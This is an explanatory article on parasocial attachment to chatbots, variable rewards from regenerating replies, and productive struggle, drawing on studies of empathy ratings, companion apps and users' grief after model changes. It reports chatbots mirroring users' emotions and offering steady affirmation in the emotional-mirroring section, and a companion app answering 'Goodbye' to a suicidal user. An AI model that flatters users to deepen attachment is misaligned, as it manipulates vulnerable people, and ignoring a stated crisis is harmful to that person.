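# Attachment to chatbots, the pull of variable rewards, and how both differ from productive creative struggle

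## What do parasocial attachment, variable reward and productive struggle mean?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. Some, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose chatbots. Others, such as Replika and Character.AI, are companion apps, which their makers sell mainly for friendship, romance or roleplay. People return to both kinds largely because they are useful, but at least some users also feel two other pulls. One is parasocial attachment, an emotional bond with a figure that cannot care in return. The other is variable reward, a reward whose arrival or size nobody can predict from one attempt to the next. Productive struggle differs from both because it is effort on a hard task that improves the work, the person's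 ability, or both.

All three can occur in one evening. Suppose that Ruth, an office manager, has to give a speech at a colleague's retirement party. At nine o'clock she opens ChatGPT and first describes a quarrel with her sister. The reply is warm and responds to the detail that hurt most, and she goes on writing for another twenty minutes. Then she asks for an opening joke. The first is flat, so she uses regeneration, pressing a button that produces another reply to the same prompt, until she gets a good joke on the fourth try. She presses the button five more times in case there is a better one. Toward ten she turns to the middle of the speech, where she has to say what the colleague was like to work with. The chatbot's suggestions don't help, since only Ruth knew him. She writes the passage herself, badly, asks which sentence is weakest, and rewrites it three times. A log of the evening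 would show a single long session, although she had different reasons for continuing with the quarrel, the jokes and the speech.

### Parasocial attachment

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship in a 1956 essay about radio, television and film, whose audiences came to feel that they knew the performers personally. They described it as a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a nightly news anchor, misses the anchor on vacation days and may grieve when the anchor retires, though the two have never met. Researchers now distinguish parasocial interaction, which happens during the broadcast, from the parasocial relationship, which persists between broadcasts.

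Horton and Wohl described parasocial interaction as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues point by point that chatbots don't fit this description. A news anchor cannot hear the viewer, but a chatbot and its user each respond to what the other has just written, so neither controls the exchange alone. Many chatbots also adapt to their users, and users put in work too. Banks defines reciprocity minimally, as exchange in which each side's move depends on the other's, and by that definition a chatbot reciprocates whenever it replies. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, still apply the parasocial framework to companion apps, but they note that AI agents, unlike celebrities, can "talk back".

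The old word "parasocial" is still partly right. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, judge chatbots by the standards that psychologists apply to close human relationships. They find that influence runs in both directions, but very unevenly. A chatbot can change a person's moods and habits, while the person can change only the chatbot's replies, not the underlying model. A chatbot also has no tangible needs, so its user never gets to give anything up for it. Ruth's words might hurt her sister, who might then stop answering the phone, but nothing happens to ChatGPT if Ruth never opens it again.

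Banks argues that asymmetry does not disqualify a relationship, since relationships between parents and children are asymmetric, and people project inner lives onto their dogs without anybody calling those bonds parasocial. But the dog seems a poor example, because it gets hungry and can pine. Something is at stake for it whatever its owner projects, and that is in doubt with a chatbot. Banks is more convincing in insisting that nobody can fully understand another mind, which makes "cannot care in return" a judgement about present systems and not an observation. That judgement is still reasonable, and it is the part of the parasocial idea that carries over from television to chatbots.

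Some researchers prefer the word "pseudosocial". Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about chatbot use that felt addictive. Their paper, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, uses the word for bonds with the chatbot itself. It keeps "parasocial" for people who use a chatbot to spend time with a television character or celebrity they admire, where the original one-sided bond remains and the chatbot only lets the admired figure reply. An advantage of "pseudosocial" is that it acknowledges the conversation without implying real companionship. The two terms still overlap, though. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* calls children's relationships with AI companions "pseudo-social" but also treats them as an extension of parasocial ones. Banks would probably dislike the newer word too, since "pseudo"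 means "false" and Banks's complaint is largely that people now hear "parasocial" as "unreal".

Users often become attached to chatbots they don't regard as human. Participants in *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025), for example, had deep emotional attachments to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots had human qualities such as sentience.

The feeling does not require a sophisticated program, either. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, usually regarded as the first chatbot, which imitated a psychotherapist. It did little more than search what people typed for certain patterns and turn their own words into replies. If someone complained about their mother, it might ask them to say more about their family. Smith and colleagues recount that people who tried ELIZA still felt that it truly understood them, and even asked for time alone with it.

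### Variable reward

Unlike ELIZA, which followed a script, a large language model produces text partly by chance. At each step, the model gives every possible next word (or, often, piece of a word) a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a reply so far reads "The party was", and the model gives "loud" a probability of 0.5, "short" 0.3 and "lovely" 0.2. The software would then pick "loud" about half the time. It adds the chosen word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

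If you press the button twice, the chance of drawing the same word both times is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38, so the two replies will differ at this word 62% of the time. If three words in a row offered a choice like this one, the replies would agree on all three only about once in eighteen attempts (0.38³ ≈ 0.055). The differences also compound, because a sentence that begins with "a lovely party" tends to continue differently from one that begins with "a loud party". Many words in real text are close to certain, and two replies to a factual question will often give the same answer in different words. Jokes and stories leave more room for variation. Developers can also sharpen the probabilities, so that the most likely word is nearly always chosen, or flatten them for more variety.

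So Ruth could not know whether the fifth joke would beat the fourth. The effect of this on her behaviour is a matter of reinforcement, in which a consequence makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. Reinforcement is positive when the behaviour brings something pleasant, such as a good joke, and negative when it removes something unpleasant, such as lingering anger after a quarrel. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that connects actions to rewards. If every tenth press of a button brought a reward, the schedule would be fixed. On a variable-ratio schedule, the reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions, such as two presses, then nineteen, then nine. Slot machines pay this way, so players cannot tell from a loss when they will next win. Psychologists first studied such schedules in experiments with rats and pigeons, and research on gambling and the brain chemical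 dopamine came later. Shen and colleagues report that earlier researchers listed chatbots' non-deterministic replies among design features that might encourage addictive use, though that is a hypothesis and not a measured effect.

### Productive struggle

Ruth worked hardest on the middle of her speech, but a struggle is productive only if the effort improves something. An hour spent fighting a jammed printer leaves nobody better off. Ruth's rewritten passage was better than her first attempt, and she may also have learned something about describing people that she could use in her next speech (theories covered later address why difficulty should help people learn). Her use of a chatbot doesn't settle whether the struggle was productive. It helped her find the weak sentence, and she fixed it herself. Even the jokes aren't a perfectly clear counterexample. Pressing the button again took no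 judgement, but picking the best of nine jokes took some, and people do get better at judging.

### Frequent use, liking, attachment, dependence and addiction

Treating these five as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion about chatbots. Frequent use means only a high number of sessions or hours. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which reports a four-week randomized trial, argues that high usage alone cannot explain how chatbots affect people's emotional and social lives. Frequent users do not necessarily enjoy chatbots, either. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Among those who used chatbots, 49% did so at least once a day, but only 36% enjoyed it a great deal or a fair amount. Even if everyone in that 36% were a daily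 user, about one chatbot user in eight would still be using them daily without much enjoying it.

Attachment is a bond with a particular figure. John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory to explain what infants want from their caregivers, and later psychologists extended it to adults. In this theory, the bond has four functions. The person tries to stay close to the figure, turns to the figure for comfort when upset (a safe haven), draws confidence from the figure to go out and try things (a secure base), and feels distress when separated. Ruth used ChatGPT as a safe haven for twenty minutes, which falls well short of all four. A man named Mike came closer. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that he told Banks his heart was broken when the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023 and he lost his chatbot, Anne.

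Surveys mostly capture milder forms of attachment. Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* describes a Waseda University study of 265 people, in which about 39% saw AI as a constant, dependable presence in their lives. Nearly three quarters had sought advice from it, but that is weak evidence of a bond because people also seek advice from search engines.

Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot to manage one's feelings, with distress when it is unavailable. Attachment also involves that distress, but dependence adds the need. An attached person may have friends, a spouse and other ways of calming down, while a dependent person has come to rely on the chatbot for this. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* cites earlier work reporting that users who depend emotionally on Replika often perceive it as having needs and emotions that they must attend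 to.

Addiction is the strongest of the five terms. Researchers who apply it to behaviour rather than drugs often start from six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths set out.

| Component | Meaning | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour | Planning the next chat all through a meeting |
| Mood modification | The person uses the activity to change how they feel | Opening the app in order to calm down |
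| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Needing two hours where twenty minutes used to do |
| Withdrawal | Stopping or cutting back brings unpleasant feelings | Irritability on a day without the app |
| Conflict | The activity interferes with the rest of life | Losing sleep or missing coursework |
| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | Deleting the app and reinstalling it |

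Some of these are harmless on their own. People who are newly in love, or halfway through writing a novel, show salience and mood modification. Conflict and relapse are stronger signs of addiction because they concern harm and loss of control. *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, a critique of the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", makes this objection to at least four questionnaires whose designers modelled them on the criteria for substance use disorders. It argues that the label requires, among other things, convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control, and that intensive or habitual use does not meet this standard.

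### How many people use chatbots, and for what

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, and 24% used them daily. Ten percent used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among chatbot users, those shares were 20% and 8%, compared with 86% who used them to search for information. Younger adults are more likely to seek emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Only 3% of adults used Character.AI, the one companion app among the seven chatbots in the survey, while 44% used ChatGPT. People therefore probably do much of their confiding in general-purpose chatbots.

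Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University report on a survey in May, gives a much larger figure, with 27% of internet-using adults in the United States using AI for social, emotional and personal purposes. Shimabukuro (2026) notes that these purposes include amusing or entertaining oneself, and that the report does not say how many people qualified on that ground alone. Pew's figures suggest that entertainment may have inflated the total, since 25% of adults in that survey used chatbots for fun or entertainment. The Elon results seem closer to Pew's on a narrower question. Of the people in the 27%, 31% consider their chatbot a friend, or about 8% of internet-using adults, and 43% agreed that AI understands them.

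## Why do people feel understood by a chatbot?

The 43% in the Elon survey who agreed that AI understands them were describing part of what psychologists call perceived responsiveness, the sense that a conversation partner understands, values and cares about you. This sense is a belief about the partner, so it can be wrong in either direction. A husband may know exactly why his wife is upset, but if he says nothing, she won't feel any better understood.

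Experimenters usually ask the simpler question of whether a reply made people "feel heard". Attention alone rarely produces this feeling. According to *Feeling Heard: Experiences of Listening (or Not) at Work*, speakers felt heard when the listener made a reasonable attempt to meet their needs. In many of their stories the listener did so over a long period, in one case by coming back to a woman every week.

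### How disclosure builds closeness

Closeness between two people tends to grow when one discloses something and the other responds with understanding and care, which makes it feel safer to disclose more. Usually the listener discloses something too. When Ruth spent twenty minutes telling ChatGPT about her sister, it picked out the detail that hurt most and she told it more, but it had no family troubles of its own to share.

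In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) put 492 university students through a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. After each answer, participants read a partner's answer to the same question. Real students had written some of these answers, and PaLM 2, an older Google model, had written the rest in the voices of invented students. Participants then rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost merged.

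Among participants who answered personal questions and believed their partner was human, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI's answers and 3.85 with the human ones. After small talk, closeness was higher with the human answers (4.33 to 3.82), though that gap could be due to chance. The most likely reason for the AI's higher score on personal questions is that its answers disclosed more, with more words about the self, emotions and other people. Participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words (a correlation of 0.24) and disclosed slightly more in return (0.18). Both correlations are weak and come from only six human and six AI partners. How much participants disclosed did not reliably predict how close they felt, so the experiment better supports the idea that a partner's openness encourages people to open up than the idea that opening up makes them feel closer.

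The researchers had also prepared every answer in advance, so no partner, human or AI, ever responded to anything the participant wrote. Participants still rated their closeness about a point higher at the end than at the start. It seems that people can begin to feel close to a partner who only appears to be listening.

### What a chatbot supplies and what it lacks

A chatbot's most obvious advantage is speed. Someone who admits something embarrassing to a friend by text may wait an hour for a reply, regretting the message the whole time. ChatGPT replies within seconds, at any time of night, so the person can confide something else right away.

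A chatbot's reply also tends to restate the user's feeling. When one woman in an experiment described a coworker who kept causing her problems with a lottery machine, Microsoft's Bing Chat summarised the trouble and added, "You must feel very angry and helpless." cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course page, reprints part of the experiment's public data. Eight of the ten AI replies on the page contain the words "that sounds like a very". ELIZA used formulas too, but Bing Chat's replies also got the particulars right. Each participant saw only one reply, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might begin to notice the formula.

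People also expect a chatbot not to judge them. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late to work and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants then wrote about this to a supposed coworker or a supposed AI system, and all heard the same recorded words of support. Those who thought an AI had answered were less afraid of being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). A second experiment, with 1,099 people, found a similar difference when the human was a stranger on a support hotline, so the coworker's familiarity was not the reason. They ran both experiments in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In 2023, they had 448 people talk live with a human or an AI about a real unpleasant encounter, and those who talked with the AI were again less afraid of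 being judged.

Memory lets the loop continue from one day to the next. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of people who use companion apps, describes a woman who felt increasingly bonded to her companion as it learned more about her and their conversations changed. Her experience resembles the weekly check-ins with the good listener at work.

A chatbot has no life of its own to disclose. If Ruth asks about its family, it must either admit that it has none or invent one, as PaLM 2 did. This may be less of a handicap than it seems for making her feel heard. In the Bing Chat experiment, human responders talked about their own experiences more often than Bing Chat did and gave less effective emotional support, perhaps because a listener who answers with her own story changes the subject. The lack probably matters more for common ground, one of the five components of feeling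 heard in *Feeling heard: Operationalizing a key concept for social relations*. The paper's questionnaire items on common ground are phrased in terms of "we".

A chatbot also gives up nothing by listening, and it cannot choose to do something else. If a friend who could have gone to bed stays on the phone until midnight, Ruth learns that she matters to that friend. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of how language models behave as companions, gives "I'm always here to listen" as an example of a reply that encourages a parasocial bond. The sentence may well be true, but it would be equally true for anyone else who opened the app, so Ruth learns nothing about herself from it.

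### The experiments on feeling heard

Readers who don't know the source often find AI replies warmer than human ones. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, covers eight studies that measured empathy, and in most of them AI replies did as well as physicians' or better. In one, clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' answers. Those physicians were answering strangers on an online forum, where they may have been less warm than in other medical settings. But Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that AI replies were rated as more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders.

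In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had the recipients themselves, rather than outside raters, rate the replies. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives, and either another person or Bing Chat wrote a reply. The researchers then told each recipient that the reply came from a human or from an AI, and this label was false about half the time. This let them measure the effects of the true source and the label separately. The table gives cjleelab's calculations of both effects, in points on a seven-point scale, for the 456 people who rated their replies.

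| What recipients rated | Effect of AI writing the reply | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| Whether the responder understood them | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

The label lowered how heard recipients felt by the same amount for AI and human replies, so the two effects can be added together. A truthfully labelled AI reply would therefore score only about a tenth of a point below a truthfully labelled human one (0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11). In a summary by USC (2024), the researchers' university, Wakslak describes the effects as essentially cancelling out. The label removed the AI's advantage, but recipients still felt about as heard as they would have by a person.

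People rate a reply lower when they believe a machine wrote it. This label effect has held up well. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated it in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, and only the label varied. People who believed a human had written to them found the reply more empathic and supportive. In the first study, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations, so a random person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group roughly 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with 272 people and a newer model and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

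Labeling a reply as AI lowers some parts of perceived responsiveness more than others. People seem quite willing to believe that a machine understands them, but much less willing to believe that it cares. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that Rubin and colleagues also prompted the AI to write different kinds of empathic reply. The label made almost no difference to ratings of replies that showed an understanding of what the person felt. But people rated replies that expressed shared feeling or care higher if they thought a human wrote them. Zhao found a similar pattern, and the results from Yin and colleagues were broadly similar, with the AI label lowering ratings of accuracy least and connection most.

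*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies, each with between 148 and 196 participants, in which replies were truthfully labelled as human or AI. Participants chose whether a human or ChatGPT would respond to a situation, and they picked the human between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher for empathy and for making them feel heard. The difference was more than 0.8 points out of seven when student research assistants wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 when the human replies came from crisis responders or had been judged highly empathetic by earlier raters. It was 0.26 in the fourth study, where participants described their own experiences and strangers recruited online wrote the human replies.

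This result looks better for AI than the near tie in 2024, though the study designs differ. Participants in the newer studies read an AI reply only when they had asked for one, which may have made them more receptive. Those studies also used a newer model.

### What the label means for people who always know

Someone who opens ChatGPT or Replika already knows that a machine will answer, so the high ratings that AI responses get when labeled as human don't apply. But knowing this may lower these users' ratings less than it did the average participant's. USC reports that the effect was smaller among people with a more positive view of AI, and people who confide in chatbots presumably have such a view.

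People feel less close to a conversation partner when they know it is an AI, but they can still grow closer to it. Kleinert and colleagues told some participants that their partner was an AI, and those participants felt less close to it at the end than the others did (3.72 against 4.17). Their closeness still rose by about a point during the conversation. They also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words instead of 198, so they may have felt less close partly because people put less into a conversation with a machine.

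The AI label can even help. In Raveendhran and Foulk's first two experiments, identical words did more good when people believed that an AI had said them, because they worried less about what it thought of them. In the researchers' pilot survey, people expected much less empathy from AI than from humans (2.69 against 6.41 out of seven), and in later experiments the AI exceeded expectations by more than human supporters did. Low expectations are easy to exceed, but they may rise as people get used to chatbots. Raveendhran and Foulk studied only minor upsets and measured feelings immediately afterwards. A later section covers how disclosure to a chatbot affects loneliness over weeks.

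All these experiments compare a chatbot with a human who has agreed to respond, usually a stranger. But Ruth's alternatives at nine in the evening were a friend who might not pick up, the sister she had just quarrelled with, and nobody. A friend who knows both sisters could probably make Ruth feel more understood than any of the strangers in these studies. Even if a chatbot did worse than that friend, it could still be better than having nobody to talk to.

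### Emotional mirroring and human-likeness

Experiments with single replies cannot show how a user and a chatbot respond to each other's expressed emotions over a conversation. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations that companion app users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A program scored each message from 0 to 1 on eight emotions, and the researchers compared users' messages with the chatbot's replies.

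The chatbots mirrored their users' emotions, especially the pleasant ones. For every increase of 0.1 in a user's joy, the joy in the reply rose by about 0.033, compared with 0.011 for anger. Overall, the chatbots were also more joyful and optimistic than their users, and less angry or disgusted. The average similarity between a message and its reply was 0.46, but this is weaker evidence of mirroring than it looks. Chu and colleagues test it against zero, and scores that cannot be negative will nearly always give a similarity above zero. A more convincing test found that the emotions of user and chatbot moved together more closely in real conversations than in randomly matched ones. Users were also the first to show a strong emotion in seven of the eight categories, so the chatbots were mostly following their users' lead.

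Chu and colleagues suggest that mirroring creates an illusion of intimacy by engaging the same processes that bond people to each other. They trace the mirroring to training that rewards agreeable replies (a later section explains how). But they did not measure whether users felt closer to chatbots that mirrored them more. Ordinary use may also look different, since the typical screenshot held only five turns and people post the conversations they find striking or funny.

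Rupprechter and Dienlin come closer to measuring attachment. Their study of 550 participants from 64 countries was preregistered, meaning they published their hypotheses before analysing the data. People who found their chatbot more human-like were more attached to it, apparently because they got more out of the conversations and had more of them. It is hard to tell which causes which, since people who are fond of a chatbot may come to see it as more human. But in the experiments in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, people felt more affiliation with language models that mimicked human psychological traits, which supports the idea that human-likeness encourages attachment. Even users who deny that a chatbot is sentient can find the way it talks human-like.

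### Does simulated understanding count?

Some researchers hold that feeling understood is the benefit, whoever or whatever provides it. Wenger and colleagues describe this as a recipient-focused view of empathy. Its best argument is that we already judge human comfort this way. If a nurse at the end of a night shift says the right thing to a frightened patient while thinking about her bus home, the patient is still comforted, and nobody would call the comfort fake. Human empathy also runs out, and people give more of it to those they love than to strangers. A chatbot responds as patiently to the tenth complaint as to the first, and it is available to people who have nobody else to tell.

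Critics reply that understanding requires someone who understands. Unlike feeling warm, feeling understood includes a belief that somebody has grasped your situation and that it matters to them. If that belief is false, you have the feeling without the thing you wanted. A man who learns that his wife has only pretended to love him for twenty years would not say he had received the benefit of love all along. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait so that a human would read their story, even though they would get no reply, so they can't have been waiting for comforting words.

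The comparison with the deceived husband applies less well to most chatbot users because, unlike him, they are not wrong about what they are dealing with. Researchers can ask users whether they believe the chatbot cares. If users don't believe it, the charge of deception is much weaker, and feeling understood by a chatbot seems more like feeling understood by a novelist who died a century ago.

Critics argue that empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, which shows the recipient that they matter. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, while the critics' argument assumes they would think it had put in less. Participants may have been rating how much effort a person would have needed to write the same words.

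Researchers can also test how accurately an AI understands someone, at least when understanding means working out what that person feels. Participants in Yin and colleagues' study rated their own emotions, and the AI's guesses were closer to those ratings than untrained humans' guesses were. But AI can also misunderstand people badly. In one exchange that Chu and colleagues reprint, a user wrote that they would try to end their life that night, and the companion app answered "Goodbye". The reply fits the tone of a farewell but shows no understanding of what the user meant.

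No experiment can settle whether it is good to feel cared for by a chatbot that does not care. Suppose Ruth sleeps well after her twenty minutes with ChatGPT and makes up with her sister in the morning. Both sides could agree that the conversation helped her and still disagree about whether it gave her what she wanted when she started typing.

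## How do people become attached to a chatbot, and what happens when it changes?

Ruth felt understood for one evening, which is not yet a bond. According to social penetration theory, people form bonds over many conversations as both gradually disclose more. Hwang and colleagues tested how well the theory fits companion apps by surveying 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI, then following some of them for four weeks.

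In the survey, people who credited their chatbot with more agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) tended to feel more like they were with a friend. People who felt this more strongly also engaged more in the conversations, and those who engaged more were more attached. Human-likeness also mattered when the researchers considered it alone, much as it did in Rupprechter and Dienlin's study. But when they considered all of the users' impressions together, only agency consistently predicted the feeling of being with a friend. Participants answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't show which of these came first.

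### Four weeks with a plain chatbot

For the second study, Hwang and colleagues built a chatbot called Study Bot on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. They instructed it to listen, respond and keep each reply under 150 words, and gave it no personality. It could draw on earlier conversations with the same person. In the first week, 110 of the survey's participants talked with it, and 84 were still taking part in the fourth. After each weekly conversation, they answered the same questions they had answered about their own companion. The table shows how many points lower they rated Study Bot than their companion, mostly on seven-point scales.

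| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Feeling of connection | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Expected distress if unable to use it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

After a single conversation, participants rated their attachment to Study Bot only 0.30 points below their attachment to their own companion, a gap that could be due to chance. Few people are likely to bond with a plain chatbot that fast, so participants probably carried over their feelings about their own companion, which is also how Hwang and colleagues explain it. In the second week, the gap between the two chatbots widened on 16 of the 22 measures, perhaps because people had started to notice what Study Bot lacked. It then narrowed on most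 of them.

The recovery suggests that people can warm to a chatbot over a few conversations, but the evidence is modest. Eleven people left between the second and fourth weeks, and if they were the ones who liked Study Bot least, their departure would have raised the later averages. The researchers also paid participants every week, so coming back was not itself a sign of attachment. Because all the participants already used a companion app, the study cannot show how a first bond forms. Hwang and colleagues project that most ratings would match completely after two to four more conversations, but this forecast is weak because it relies on a curve fitted to only a few weekly averages.

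The gaps that remained seem more revealing than those that closed. In the fourth week, Study Bot was still 0.81 points behind on intensity, a measure that included whether the companion was "irreplaceable to me". The distress people expected if they lost access hardly changed. A month was enough for a new chatbot to feel familiar but not irreplaceable, and being irreplaceable is much closer to what attachment means.

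Familiarity may still explain much of what people feel. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study that found users often relied on chatbots for stability, but the bond rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

### People who were not looking for a companion

Everyone in Hwang and colleagues' study had chosen a companion app, but some people become attached to a chatbot they started using for something else. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, given the pseudonym Vera. In 2023, Vera began using AI for small tasks like calculating the calories in her dogs' food or writing a short poem. She found Claude personable and kept talking to it. In November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude, which she calls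 Teddy, declared their love for each other. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait, "it just kind of happened."

A general-purpose chatbot makes this drift easy because the user never has to decide to seek comfort. Someone who asks for help with an email to their landlord may mention how worried they are and get a kind reply. If the reply helps, they are a little more likely to mention their worries next time, and eventually they may open the chatbot for that reason alone. Because they never chose a companion app, they would not see a warning placed on one.

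People's circumstances also affect whether they become attached. Vera is married, but her husband works a lot, and her friends and family live in another country. She described her options as talking to herself, the dogs or the chatbot. Rob, a software engineer whom Tait also interviewed, began his relationship with an AI girlfriend called Lani while he was caring for two ill relatives and felt that his family and other supporters were failing him. He said he would "absolutely" have accepted if a good friend had offered lunch and a talk about his troubles. Neither seems to have preferred a chatbot to an available friend, though two people who agreed to a magazine interview cannot show how common such histories are.

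### Are these bonds attachment in the strict sense?

Attachment, as psychologists define it, is different from love. Checking for the four functions from attachment theory (closeness, a safe haven, a secure base and distress at separation) is a stricter test than asking people how attached they feel. *Human-AI attachment*, a theory paper, describes a dispute over whether researchers should apply this test strictly. Some scholars complain that work on AI has moved away from the classic definition and want researchers to keep to it.

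According to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed a 15-item AI Attachment Scale in five studies with 1,259 people. The scale measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for the AI. Emotional closeness includes comfort, so it resembles a safe haven, but none of the three corresponds to a secure base or to distress at separation. A person could therefore score high without being attached in Bowlby and Ainsworth's sense.

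In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues assessed the evidence using the stricter definition. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they examined 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025, ten of them peer-reviewed. They separated physical robots from software, and scripted chatbots from those that generate their own replies. Impram told Dolan that physical presence, responsiveness and conversational flexibility create different conditions for a relationship. Bonds with physical robots are therefore poor evidence about bonds with software such as Replika.

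The reviewers concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, which a later section discusses. They describe a wide range of involvement, not a single path from warm feelings to disorder. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Even that much support does not establish attachment, since people can also feel supported by a good doctor whom they see twice a year and would not miss in between.

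The review has weaknesses of its own. It interprets studies rather than pooling their results, and it does not claim to cover every relevant one. The records of the original database search had not survived, so the researchers rechecked each source, dropping two and adding a study they had overlooked. The review also concludes only that proof of attachment is missing, so better studies might still find it.

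Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School is more confident. He argues that people who use AI companions show evidence of all four functions, in a May 2026 working paper summarised in HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. In a study of 14 Replika users, for example, people stayed close to their companion by making it part of their lunch or bedtime routines. In another study, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, so Vera's love for Claude may be unusual.

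De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they offer instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection, a combination human partners rarely provide. He adds that users may also feel responsible for a companion that seems to have needs. They might then keep opening the app partly for the companion's sake.

Much of the disagreement between De Freitas and the reviewers is about what would count as proof. Separate studies of routines, comfort and distress in different people can give some evidence for each function, but they cannot establish attachment, which requires one person to show all four functions towards the same figure. The secure base seems the hardest to demonstrate, because a researcher would have to show that the bond helps people go out and do things. Tait's article contains some encouraging claims of this kind, including that Vera's self-esteem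 has improved and that Rob now asks for what he needs, but those claims come from text that the two chatbots generated in reply to Tait's questions.

### When the companion changes

Companies have taken away people's chatbot companions several times, creating natural experiments that researchers could hardly run themselves. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, and the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that the change led customers to feel that their companion's identity had not survived, and that this perception predicted mourning. This suggests that many were grieving for someone they thought had gone, not only for a feature they had paid for.

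OpenAI set off a similar reaction with a product it did not sell for companionship. As *She's Like a Person but Better* recounts, the company withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025 when it introduced GPT-5. After widespread complaints, it temporarily restored the old model and tried to make the new one "warmer and friendlier". It withdrew GPT-4o again in 2026.

In a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas and his colleagues compared the 2023 and 2025 changes. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*, an article for Harvard's news service, that the researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update. The table gives the main results.

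| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about loss rose on both forums too. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

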